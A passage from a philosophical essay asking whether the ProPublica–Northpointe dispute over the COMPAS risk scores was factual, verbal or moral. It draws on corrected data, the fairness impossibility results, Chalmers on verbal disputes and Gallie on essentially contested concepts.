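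The theorem changes what the parties have to decide. In July 2016, ProPublica could still have accepted that equal reliability was desirable and asked for equal error rates as well. Northpointe could have treated equal error rates as a worthwhile improvement for a later version. They might then have disagreed only about which feature of the tool deserved attention first. Once they know that improving one measure beyond a certain point worsens the other, they have to say how much of each they would give up. Two people who value both standards can therefore agree on the theorem and every figure in the table, and still recommend different tools.

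## Did the two sides really agree on the facts?

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on the records and on nearly every rate computed from them. They disagreed about method, and ProPublica's case was weaker on some of those points, but none of them removes the difference in false positive rates. It is much less clear that they agreed on what the records measure. A new arrest is not the same as a new crime, and if police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, the base rates in Broward County partly reflect policing. If this uncertainty was what divided people, the dispute was not a moral disagreement under shared facts.

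### An error in the shared records

According to Equivant, Northpointe based its reply on its own analysis of "the same data". Those data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. ProPublica wanted to keep only people it could follow for two years, which excludes anyone scored after April 1, 2014. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, showed in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters had applied this rule only to people who did not reoffend. The 998 reoffenders scored later in 2014 stayed in the dataset and raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%.

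| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The correction removes only reoffenders, so it cannot change the false positive rates. It barely changes the false negative rates, because COMPAS had flagged the removed reoffenders about as often as the rest (62% versus 63%).

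The correction affects Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's. In the corrected data, about half of the flags on white defendants are mistaken, and the gap in positive predictive value grows from four points to six, or about 2.7 standard errors. The wider gap weakens the claim of predictive parity, though it still runs against white defendants. As Barenstein points out, Northpointe had reused ProPublica's dataset without finding the error, so for three years the two sides agreed on base rates that were wrong. Correcting them gives neither side much reason to change its verdict, because the error rates behind ProPublica's charge still hold and Northpointe could still argue that a six-point gap is close enough to parity.

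### Quarrels over method

In September 2016, the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp took up Northpointe's complaint about the cutoff in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not advocating for COMPAS but thought ProPublica's analysis was faulty. They objected that COMPAS estimates the probability of reoffending in three categories, which ProPublica had reduced to a yes-or-no prediction. They said an analyst who does this should group the medium scores with the high ones and then with the low ones, to see whether the result changes. ProPublica had already tried both groupings, and the disparity remained. It also found the same pattern in the separate score for violent crime, where the false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

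Flores and colleagues also thought that ProPublica had tested the wrong people. Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica chose defendants awaiting trial because Broward County used the scores mainly on them. If the objection is sound, the county may have been using the tool outside its proper purpose, but the tool still wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants.

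ProPublica's regression is more open to criticism. The finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a score above low compares two hypothetical men, one Black and one white. Both are between 25 and 45, face a felony charge, have no prior crimes and do not reoffend. ProPublica's published coefficients imply that the white man has an 18% chance of a score above low and the Black man a 26% chance.

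A comparison like this is reliable only if it adjusts correctly for other differences between the groups, above all age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct how COMPAS uses age. They found that scores fall with age, steeply at first and then more gradually, whereas Northpointe's documentation implied a straight line. The median Black defendant in Broward County was 27 and the median white defendant 33, so if a model gets the effect of age wrong, that effect can be mistaken for an effect of race. They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the scores and tried to predict the remainder. Including race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

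They could not check this reconstruction against Northpointe's secret formula. They also describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, although the table ProPublica published sorts defendants into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the regression puts the median Black and white defendants, aged 27 and 33, in the same band and so treats them as the same age.

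Rudin and colleagues then tested a rule based only on age, which flags everyone 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about ten points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. The gap in COMPAS's false positive rates was in the same direction and roughly twice as large. Because a rule that uses only age also produces unequal error rates, such rates do not show that a tool uses race. Rudin and colleagues consider ProPublica inconsistent because it adjusted for age in its regression, implying that a score could fairly depend on age, but did not account for age when it compared error rates.

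ProPublica could answer that it had two complaints. The first was that people with similar histories got different scores, and it makes sense to adjust for age when testing that. The second was that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were wrongly rated higher risk more often than white defendants. That remains true even if age explains the difference, and statistics cannot settle whether the difference would still be grounds for complaint.

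The same thing happens with the most confident of the criticisms by Flores and colleagues. They said that professional standards for educational and psychological testing already settle how to look for bias. One checks whether a score predicts the outcome equally well, and in the same way, for each group; a difference in average scores is not bias. In their sample of 5,278 defendants, the rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were:

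- 29% and 35% with low scores
- 53% and 56% with medium scores
- 73% and 75% with high scores

COMPAS does fairly well by the testing profession's definition of bias. But ProPublica had already reported the same pattern and did not think it answered the charge of bias. The profession's definition is close to Northpointe's standard, so applying it assumes much of what ProPublica disputed. The profession's choice of this definition is some evidence in its favour, since many people have thought hard about how to compare tests, but that evidence does not come from the Broward data.

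Flores and colleagues were right on one narrower point. ProPublica had claimed that high scores separated risky from safe defendants less well among Black people. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, and for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though trivial differences often reach it in a sample of more than 10,000 people. ProPublica should have dropped the claim, since its findings on error rates did not depend on it.

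### What an arrest measures

ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure recidivism. ProPublica modelled its definition on a 2009 study by Northpointe, which counted "a finger-printable arrest" that led to a charge. The problem with this measure is differential measurement error, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group after a crime, that group will look more criminal in the data, whether or not its members commit more crimes.

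A difference in policing would not have to be enormous to produce the gap in base rates in Broward County. On ProPublica's counts, Black and white defendants could have reoffended equally often if police were 1.3 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one. On Barenstein's corrected figures, the ratio would have to be 1.4. The actual ratio cannot be calculated from the arrest counts, because they omit crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

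Suppose, purely for illustration, that police caught every Black reoffender and 77% of white reoffenders, whatever their scores, and arrested nobody by mistake. The true base rate is then 51% in both groups. Of the 349 white defendants whom COMPAS seemed to have flagged wrongly, about 155 had reoffended without being caught. This changes the comparison as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants, by arrests | White defendants, by actual offences |
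|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 77% |

COMPAS now fails Northpointe's standard as well as ProPublica's. A flagged white defendant has a 77% chance of reoffending and a flagged Black defendant has a 63% chance, so a judge who treated all flags alike would overestimate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. Northpointe would have to concede that COMPAS was unfair, without giving up any of its moral principles. The accuracy of the arrest records is therefore a factual question that could, on its own, decide whether COMPAS was fair.

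ProPublica and Northpointe do not seem to have been arguing about whether arrest records accurately measure reoffending. ProPublica knew of the problem, and quoted Canadian researchers who suspected that bias in the American justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. But it did not base its charge on this, and used arrest records to identify the people who had been wrongly flagged, just as Northpointe used them to show that the flags were equally reliable. Misleading arrest records would therefore undermine both calculations.

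The records also lack information on what detained people would have done if released because, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, data on new arrests come from people who were free to be arrested. ProPublica tried to adjust for time behind bars, but no such adjustment can supply the missing behaviour. Judges in Broward County were using the scores to decide whom to release, so the scores may have affected the records that both parties used to evaluate them.

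### Assumptions that nobody can check directly

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that problems like these affect every claim that an algorithm is fair. They distinguish three spaces: the traits a decision-maker wants to know about (the *construct space*), the available data (the *observed space*), and the decisions. In predicting recidivism, the constructs might include a person's propensity to commit crime and aversion to risk. A tool must use proxies for these, such as family history of crime and age.

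They define a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe the constructs. One has to assume something about how they relate to the data, and Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

- *What you see is what you get.* The data reflect people's true traits almost exactly. More formally, the distance between any two people changes by at most a tiny amount when one moves from the constructs to the data.
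- *We're all equal.* The groups have similar traits in the construct space, so a large difference between them in the data must come from how society produces and records the data.

They prove that one can guarantee fairness, in their sense, only under the first assumption. Methods meant to prevent discrimination between groups depend on the second. Two people who make different assumptions may therefore look at the same data and recommend different tools, with no evidence to decide between them.

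In 2016 both Northpointe and ProPublica argued mostly from the first assumption, that what you see is what you get. ProPublica's standard, error-rate parity, compares people who did not reoffend *according to the records*, so it also depends on the records being accurate. Someone who held the second assumption, and believed that Black and white defendants were equally likely to reoffend, could have objected simply that COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants. ProPublica conceded that this was to be expected. The argument of Friedler and colleagues explains the wider controversy better than it explains this exchange, because people could take sides based on whether they trusted the police, without caring much about either statistical standard.

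The two assumptions also mix facts with values. Friedler and colleagues trace the debate partly to disagreement about how far abilities are innate and measurable, and partly to disagreement about how far factors beyond a person's control *should* count in decisions about them. "We're all equal" can mean that two groups offend at the same rate, or that inherited disadvantage should not be held against anyone. Someone who means the latter does not have to abandon it if the rates turn out to differ.

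### Settling the facts by stipulation

We can test whether the disagreement depends on disputed facts by imagining a case without any. Suppose every new offence in Broward County led to an arrest, police arrested nobody who was innocent, and everyone knew this. Suppose also that the base rates are 51% and 39%, and that ProPublica and Northpointe agree on why these rates differ, how judges use the flags and what detention does to people. An imperfect tool still could not meet both standards, because the impossibility result does not depend on faulty records.

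Whether anyone would still object may depend on the agreed cause. Suppose it is age. Black defendants are younger on average, and young people of both races reoffend at the same higher rate. If the tool uses only age, a Black and a white 22-year-old who will not reoffend have the same chance of being mistakenly flagged. Some people who were troubled by ProPublica's figures will probably find this acceptable. If so, they objected to unequal error rates only as a sign of something worse. Others will still think it unfair that Black defendants who do not reoffend are mistakenly flagged more often. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that any policy aimed at the young disproportionately affects African Americans.

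Now suppose the cause is poverty and unemployment that past discrimination produced. The offences are real and the scores reflect them accurately. A judge may reason that a defendant's risk to the public is the same however it arose, and that the state should repair the injustice by some other means. A critic may reply that people who have already suffered from discrimination should not also bear more of the mistakes. Both know the same history but disagree about whether it matters to the fairness of a risk score.

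Neither statistical standard can settle this because different causes can produce the same statistics, as Kilbertus pointed out. Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (*Yale Law Journal*), classes both predictive parity and equal false positive rates as measures of equality in a tool's *outputs*. If we could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free of statistical bias, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that crime rates would still reflect bias in society, including in how the law defines crime.

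ProPublica's count of new offences included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. Even with a perfect record of every such offence, somebody would still have to decide whether it should count against a person seeking release before trial. The two sides could agree on what people did and what the law says about it, but which offences ought to matter is a question about values, so it is hard to describe the facts completely without settling part of the dispute.

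The disagreement seems to survive when the facts are fixed. Philosophers discuss the standards through invented cases in which every relevant fact is given, such as Hedden's case of people with coins of known bias. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and criticises the assumption, common among computer scientists, that it captures something important. Better arrest data from Florida would not resolve his disagreement with them, because it is not about who committed which crimes there.

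### If the dispute is factual after all

A sceptic could still say that a hypothetical dispute under perfect policing has little to do with the actual one. Few of the people angry about COMPAS had considered that hypothetical. If most of them objected because they believed that arrests exaggerate Black offending, they disagreed with the tool's defenders about the facts, and better evidence might in principle resolve the disagreement. Surveys asking people about offences the police never recorded could provide some of that evidence. Until then, it would also be premature to choose between the two standards, because the rates on which both depend might be wrong.

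If the public controversy rested on different beliefs about the facts, it would give little help to opponents of moral realism. Enoch attributes many apparent moral disputes to such differences. The 2016 exchange is harder to explain this way, because each party accepted the arrest counts and used them to argue against the other.

The case also makes it harder to infer anything from how long a disagreement lasts. Mackie attributed scientific disagreement to inadequate evidence, but evidence about a hidden trait like the propensity to commit crime may always be inadequate. Two people could then argue about COMPAS indefinitely because of a factual question neither can answer, and they would look to an observer just like two people with different values. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask each person what they would say if the factual question were answered against them. If someone would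 change their verdict about COMPAS on learning that the arrest records were accurate, their disagreement was at least partly about the facts of policing.

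## Were they only using the word "fair" in two senses?

If Northpointe used "fair" to mean equal reliability and ProPublica used it to mean equal error rates, both were roughly right about COMPAS. Their quarrel would then be a *merely verbal dispute*, an apparent disagreement that disappears once the parties make clear what each means by a word.

This diagnosis seems only partly right. It explains how competent people could read the same table and each be certain that the other had made an elementary mistake. It also fits the later academic debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that scholars of algorithmic fairness "often talk past one another" because they have not made clear what they take fairness to require. The 2016 dispute was partly verbal, especially where it concerned the word "biased". But even without the disputed words, ProPublica and Northpointe still seem to differ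 over whether the pattern of errors gives a court any reason for caution.

### One word, several fields

Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, trace much of the confusion to the number of professions that use the word. They worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and had seen researchers from different fields misunderstand one another at meetings on machine learning. They blame the "rancorous debates" over COMPAS partly on "a lack of clarity about how fairness was being assessed". Instead of picking a correct definition, they surveyed how different groups of scholars use the term:

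- *Lawyers* ask whether someone has treated people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, or whether a neutral-looking rule harms one group more without a good enough business reason. They also apply the word to procedure. A fair process lets people see the evidence against them and challenge it.
- *Philosophers* connect fairness with what is morally right, and disagree about whether that depends on virtues, duties, consequences or the terms on which people would agree to live together.
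- *Social scientists* study fairness as part of social relationships and institutions. Some object to treating race as a variable that an analyst can hold fixed, because racism also shapes the data and the categories.
- *Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists* define fairness for a particular task. For dividing a cake, one definition requires that nobody prefer another person's share. For machine learning, they have proposed predictive parity, equalized odds and many other standards.

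These differences can produce purely verbal quarrels about COMPAS, in which neither side denies anything the other says. A defence lawyer may call the tool unfair because Northpointe kept the calculation secret and her client cannot challenge it. A statistician may call it fair because its flags are about equally reliable for both races.

ProPublica and Northpointe both compared statistics for Black and white defendants, so the habits of different professions do not explain why they reached opposite verdicts. Mulligan and colleagues also warn against reading such statistics as complete definitions of fairness. They suggest treating them as "operationalizations of criteria it may be unreasonable to violate", that is, as measurable signs of particular kinds of unfairness. Two people can look for different signs and still mean the same thing by "fair", just as two doctors can use different tests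 for one disease.

There is some reason to think ProPublica and Northpointe meant the same thing by "fair". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike can support either standard. Northpointe counted defendants as alike if they had the same score, and asked whether they reoffended equally often. ProPublica counted them as alike if they later behaved in the same way, and asked whether they had received similar scores. One could describe this as two meanings of "fair", or as one meaning and two opinions about which similarity matters.

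Asking each side for a definition would not settle which description is right, because people can be wrong about what their own words mean. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) imagines two people who define "bachelor" differently, one as any man and the other as any unmarried person. If they would both correct themselves after thinking about particular cases, they meant the same thing all along.

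### How to test for a verbal dispute

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test that does not depend on definitions. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The answer is yes if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, and no if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once everyone sees this, they have nothing left to argue about.

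Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises *wholly* because of that disagreement. If it arises only partly for that reason, the dispute is partly verbal. To find out, he recommends a *method of elimination*:

1. Ban the suspect word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still dispute. The new dispute must not be verbal itself, and it must be part of the original one.
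3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was.

Roughly, the new dispute is part of the old one if agreeing on whether the new sentence is true would lead reasonable parties to agree on the old one, and not merely by settling what the word means. For example, two people might stop arguing about whether Pluto is a planet if they agreed on what the president of the astronomical society had said, but that would only settle how to use "planet".

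Chalmers presents this as a rule of thumb, with an exception he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who banned it could no longer state their moral disagreements, but the disagreements might still be real.

The phrase "false positive rate" can cause a purely verbal dispute. It usually means the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the share of flagged people who did not reoffend. Suppose someone using the encyclopedia's definition argues with a ProPublica reporter about whether Black defendants had the higher rate. The encyclopedia's reader says no, citing 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, while the reporter says yes, citing 45% and 23%. If they describe each fraction in full instead of using the phrase, they will agree on all four percentages and have nothing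 left to dispute.

The dispute is verbal even though the reporter is using the phrase correctly. Cohnitz discusses a similar case, borrowed from Brendan Balcerak Jackson, in which a German speaker denies that more than seven billion people are alive. The speaker thinks "billion" means a million million, as "Billion" does in German. He is wrong about an English word but is not mistaken about the world's population.

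The slip would also remove the conflict between the two standards. The encyclopedia's quantity is 1 − PPV, so equalizing it across groups is the same as predictive parity. A tool with equal PPV and equal false negative rates, one of the options on Chouldechova's list, would then satisfy both standards even if the groups' base rates differed. The entry still correctly states that the standards conflict.

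### COMPAS without "fair" or "biased"

The first word to ban in the main dispute is "biased", because both sides used it in their central claims. ProPublica wrote under its headline that the software was "biased against blacks". According to Equivant, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. "Fair", "discriminatory" and "equitable" must be banned too, but "may", "ought" and "owe" should stay, because neither side could state a moral complaint without any moral vocabulary.

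In July 2016 both sides could have accepted all of these sentences:

- COMPAS flagged Black non-reoffenders almost twice as often as white non-reoffenders.
- Flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates.
- Police rearrested a larger share of Black defendants, so one should expect more of them to have higher scores.
- A judge who sees a score does not know whether that defendant will reoffend.

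They might still have disputed the sentence "A court may rely on a tool with this pattern of errors." It contains none of the banned words, and people who know all the figures can disagree about it. But it is too broad, because someone might reject it for an unrelated reason, such as the tool's secret formula. A narrower version is "The higher rate of mistaken flags among Black non-reoffenders is a reason for courts not to rely on the tool."

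In their main statements, the parties did not explicitly take opposite sides on this sentence. ProPublica set out to find out how accurate the tool was and whether it was biased against certain groups. Northpointe rejected both the analysis and the claims based on it, in a letter that ProPublica quoted in its article. These statements concern the software and the statistics and do not settle what courts may do.

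ProPublica and Northpointe came closest to a direct clash when Northpointe dismissed error rates as useless to criminal justice agencies and ProPublica replied on behalf of defendants. These remarks are logically compatible, since a figure can be useless to a judge at a hearing and still matter to the person she detains. But Northpointe called the unequal error rates a natural consequence of its scoring rules, which suggests that it saw nothing to correct, while ProPublica presented them as a failure. We can reasonably infer that they would have disagreed about whether the errors gave courts a reason for caution.

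Chalmers's test also requires this disagreement to be part of the dispute over bias. If ProPublica's reporters came to believe that the errors gave courts no reason for caution and defendants no grounds for complaint, they would probably withdraw the charge of bias, because they meant it as an accusation.

Suppose Northpointe's statisticians came to believe that the errors gave courts a reason for caution. They might still deny that the scale was biased in the testing profession's sense, which Flores and colleagues relied on. A score can be unbiased in this sense and still be wrong to use, as an accurate pregnancy test would be in hiring. So even if both sides came to agree about what courts should do, they might still disagree about whether to call the scale biased, as one would expect if their dispute was partly verbal.

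### Fair₁ and fair₂

When the parties offer rival definitions, Chalmers recommends a special form of his method, the *subscript gambit*. The parties replace the disputed word with two new ones, one for each side's definition, and check whether they disagree about anything expressed in the new terms. In arguments about free will, for example, freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If the parties agree about how valuable each ability is and what kind of moral responsibility it supports, their argument about what freedom "is" was verbal.

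Let *fair₁* mean that flags are equally reliable across groups, and let *fair₂* mean that error rates are equal across groups. Everyone can agree that COMPAS was nearly fair₁ and far from fair₂. They can still disagree about whether a court owes defendants a tool that is fair₂, and about how much fairness₁ is worth giving up for more fairness₂.

Using subscripts to separate the two senses of "fair" might end the argument if one tool could satisfy both. The impossibility result shows that no realistic tool can, so a designer still has to choose between them.

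ProPublica's July reply went part of the way towards settling the dispute by distinguishing two senses of "biased". It quoted Andrew Gelman's remark about the sentencer's and the defendant's perspectives, which in effect gives the word one sense for each perspective. If Northpointe had accepted both senses and agreed about how much each perspective matters, the two sides would have had only the word left to argue about. But Northpointe had rejected the charge of bias without granting that it might be true in another sense.

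By the end of that month, each side had explained which figures it relied on, so neither could easily misunderstand what the other was measuring. As Cohnitz puts it, "You cannot talk past one another and know it." A quarrel that continued after that needs another explanation, which might still not be a real disagreement. Cohnitz says that a verbal dispute would disappear if the parties separated the meanings *and were fully rational*, and a company defending its product may have other reasons to keep arguing. In the *UC Davis Law Review Online*, Hamilton (2019) lists the choice of classification error among the "discursive strategies" in the conflict. If a party chose its measure to help its case, it was not confused about the meaning of "fair".

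Someone who thinks the whole dispute is verbal could say that "owes" is ambiguous too. Chalmers considers this possibility for a Kantian, who judges acts by duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by results. If they ban "right", they can still argue about what people ought to do. If they then ban "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have reached *bedrock*, a concept so basic that no simpler terms can clarify a dispute about it, and he does not conclude that their disagreement was verbal.

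Cohnitz replies that this counts too many philosophical disputes as substantive. Two people might have different basic concepts and no words for the difference. They would then be talking past each other with no way to find out.

A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant either takes the COMPAS flag into account or ignores it. If one adviser tells her to use it and another tells her not to, she cannot follow both, however carefully they define "fair". Their advice conflicts whether they differ in their beliefs about what is right or in their preferences about what courts do.

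### Two questions instead of two meanings

ProPublica and Northpointe might also have been answering different questions. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang 2022) separates a system's predictions from the decisions based on them. In the paper's example, a bank's model estimates from a woman's income and payment record that she has a 14.8% chance of defaulting on a loan. A rule then grants loans to everyone whose chance is below 30%. The rule can distribute loans justly or unjustly, but only the estimate can be more or less accurate.

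Beigang therefore distinguishes *predictive fairness*, which requires that a model's errors not be skewed against a group, from *allocative fairness*, which requires that a decision rule distribute a good or burden according to the right principle. A system can satisfy one and not the other. Suppose a university predicts applicants' success without any skew against people with dyslexia, and admits those with the best predictions. If dyslexia should make no difference to the admission rate, the university may still be distributing places unfairly. In that case it should change its admission rule, because a more accurate model would not help.

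By Beigang's definitions, ProPublica and Northpointe gave different answers to the same question, which was whether COMPAS's predictions were fair. He classes both equalized odds and calibration as criteria of predictive fairness, because both compare predictions with what actually happened. He defines allocative fairness by how a rule would distribute goods *if the predictions were perfect*. With perfect predictions, COMPAS would not have flagged anyone who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's complaint about 805 Black defendants would disappear. That complaint therefore has to be about prediction. Beigang does not say that Northpointe was right about prediction and ProPublica was right about allocation, and his definitions do not allow it.

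Beigang's example of a biased model does not show which answer is better. The model predicts crime from people's neighbourhoods, for four white and four non-white people, and Beigang uses equalized odds to show that it is biased. But two people in each group commit a crime, so the base rates are equal. The model also fails predictive parity, since the only white person it marks for extra monitoring commits a crime, while only two of the three non-white people it marks do. Because the model fails both standards, the example does not show which to use when they conflict, as they did in Broward County.

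If we drop the assumption of perfect prediction, we can ask whether a court's *actual* decisions distribute burdens justly, a question that fits ProPublica's complaint well. Northpointe could reply that its score was sound and that the court caused any injustice, but the score influences the court's decisions. If a judge detains everyone who is flagged, every mistaken flag becomes a mistaken detention, and the racial gap in false positive rates becomes a racial gap in rates of mistaken detention. To narrow that gap while using the same scores, the court would have to depart from the flags, for instance by using a different cutoff for each race.

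Northpointe also did more than predict. Its labels of low, medium and high risk already suggest how to treat the people in each band. The distinction makes both sides right only if Northpointe was defending the score as an estimate and took no view on whether courts should act on it. That is hard to believe, because Northpointe sold the score to people who make such decisions and defended it by appealing to what they need to know.

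### How much of the dispute was verbal?

Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence they dispute. Suppose a statistician calls COMPAS fair, meaning only that it predicts about equally well for both races, and a reporter calls it unfair, meaning only that it wrongly flagged Black non-reoffenders more often. They don't disagree. Some of the academic argument about the correct definition of fairness may be like this. But two people who give a judge opposite advice about the tool do disagree, whatever words they use.

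The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was partly verbal. Northpointe could defend COMPAS as "unbiased" in a technical sense, while ProPublica used "biased" as an accusation, and this made a moral complaint look like a mistake in statistics. Without the word, they would still disagree about whether defendants who would not have reoffended have a complaint when such defendants are wrongly rated high risk more often in their group than in another. ProPublica thought they did, while Northpointe's defence implied that they did not.

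The verbal part of the dispute also mattered. Chalmers allows that arguments about words can matter when a word expresses approval or condemnation, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. "Biased" also expresses condemnation. A county will find it hard to keep using software it agrees is biased, so both sides had reason to fight over the word even after each knew what the other meant.

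## Is it a dispute about what fairness should mean?

ProPublica and Northpointe may have disagreed about what "fair" should mean for risk scores. This would have been a genuine disagreement and one worth having, because if a county will only use scores it considers fair, whoever settles what "fair" means also settles which scores the county uses. This explanation is plausible for part of their exchange, but the moral dispute remains, because the main reason to care which statistic counts as fairness is a view about how courts should treat defendants.

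### One concept, two conceptions

Philosophers often distinguish a *concept*, which the parties to an argument share, from their rival *conceptions* of it, which are different accounts of what it requires. John Rawls applied this idea to justice. People with opposed views of justice can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons, and still disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary.

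The shared concept in the COMPAS dispute could be the principle of treating like cases alike, which can support either standard. If cases are alike when defendants have the same score, or at least the same flag, we should compare Brisha Borden with the white defendants whom COMPAS also flagged. Flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at similar rates. If cases are alike when defendants later behave the same way, we should compare her with the white defendants who, like her, did not reoffend. COMPAS flagged them about half as often as Black defendants who did not reoffend.

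Neither kind of likeness is obviously the right one. People with the same score are alike only as far as the tool can distinguish them, and a cruder tool would give more people the same score. People with the same later conduct may have been very different at the hearing, since some who did not reoffend had been likely to. The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't help us choose, because anyone who applies it must already have decided which likeness matters.

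In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach argue that similarity between people is contested. They criticise computer scientists who define fairness as treating similar people similarly and assume that society can agree on how to measure similarity. The same difficulty arises when comparing groups, as Borden's case shows.

Writers also draw the distinction between concepts and conceptions in two ways, as Väyrynen notes in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*. A conception can be a proposed definition of a property, or an account of what gives things that property, such as a moral theory's list of the features that make acts right. ProPublica's complaint fits the second description better, because its reporters presented unequal error rates as something that made COMPAS unfair but never defined fairness as equal error rates.

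Väyrynen adds that making the distinction precise requires deciding how much belongs to the concept itself. Flores and colleagues, who relied on the testing profession's standards, would probably say that equal prediction is part of the concept of an unbiased test. ProPublica could call equal prediction one conception among others.

### Measures and what they measure

Like Friedler and colleagues, Jacobs and Wallach distinguish *constructs*, which nobody can observe directly, from the data that stand in for them. They call a way of measuring a construct an *operationalization*. Income, for example, is one operationalization of socioeconomic status. They treat fairness itself as a construct and statistical standards as ways of measuring it.

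Jacobs and Wallach think that the two sides of the COMPAS debate understood fairness differently but argued as if they disagreed only about how to measure it. Two economists would disagree only about measurement if they agreed on what socioeconomic status is but not on whether income alone captures it. On Jacobs and Wallach's account, predictive parity expresses the idea that a score should mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, while error-rate parity expresses the idea that both groups should experience comparable errors. They regard the choice between these understandings as a choice of values, and object that the mathematics hides this choice from the people it affects most.

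The 2016 exchange contained both sorts of disagreement. One was about how to measure unequal errors. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as flags, and ProPublica replied with figures for high scores alone. Northpointe also called error rates useless to criminal justice agencies, and measuring them better would not have answered that objection.

One weakness in the argument is that Jacobs and Wallach describe each understanding of fairness in words that closely follow its statistic. If every statistic expresses a different understanding of fairness, no dispute about fairness can be about measurement. Mulligan and colleagues, who suggested treating such statistics as signs of particular kinds of unfairness, could say that both statistics reflect a single understanding.

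We can test this by asking what each side would accept as a substitute for its own measure. An economist who measures status by income will usually switch if someone offers a better measure of status. ProPublica did not accept equal reliability as a better measure of what it had been looking for. It granted Northpointe's figure but said it was not the whole story. That supports Jacobs and Wallach's view, but it would also make sense if ProPublica thought of fairness as one thing with several parts.

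### Is fairness an essentially contested concept?

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie studied concepts with several parts that people rank differently. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles. The game has no scoring system, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, others in swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions. They all use "champions" to mean the team that plays best, but no rule determines which style is best. Gallie thought that the concepts of art, democracy and social justice were similar, in that people can support their views about them with respectable arguments but no argument can end the dispute.

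Gallie gave five conditions that define an essentially contested concept and two more that distinguish it from a confused one, where a single word covers two things that nobody needed to argue about. The fairness of a risk score meets some of the seven better than others:

1. *The concept expresses approval of an achievement.* "Fair" does this, and "biased" expresses the corresponding condemnation.
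2. *The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.* A fair risk score might have to be equally reliable for each group, spread its errors evenly, use only relevant questions and be open to challenge.
3. *People can rank the parts differently without absurdity.* Northpointe put equal reliability first, and ProPublica gave great weight to equal error rates. In Gallie's game, though, every team has to give some weight to every skill, because nobody can bowl with speed and no direction. Northpointe came close to giving error rates no weight at all.
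4. *Changing circumstances can modify the achievement in ways that nobody can predict.* The impossibility proofs are an example, because they made it unreasonable to ask one tool to meet both standards.
5. *Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.* ProPublica showed this in its July reply, when it accepted that the tool did what it should from a judge's perspective. Northpointe knew that its view was contested but blamed technical mistakes.
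6. *All sides accept the authority of some original example.* For democracy, Gallie suggested a long tradition of revolts and reforms directed against inequality. ProPublica and Northpointe did not appeal to any shared example. The best candidate may be the impartial judge, whom both could claim to follow.
7. *Competition between the rival uses plausibly helps the achievement to develop.* The dispute did lead researchers to look for ways of combining the standards. But Gallie warned that the cost of such competition may be too high, and defendants bear that cost if courts keep using a disputed score while the argument continues.

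The COMPAS dispute meets the first four of Gallie's conditions fairly well and the fifth in part. The evidence is weakest for the last two, which he needed to separate contested concepts from confused ones. His conditions therefore give little reason to reject the suspicion that "fair" is just one word for two separate demands.

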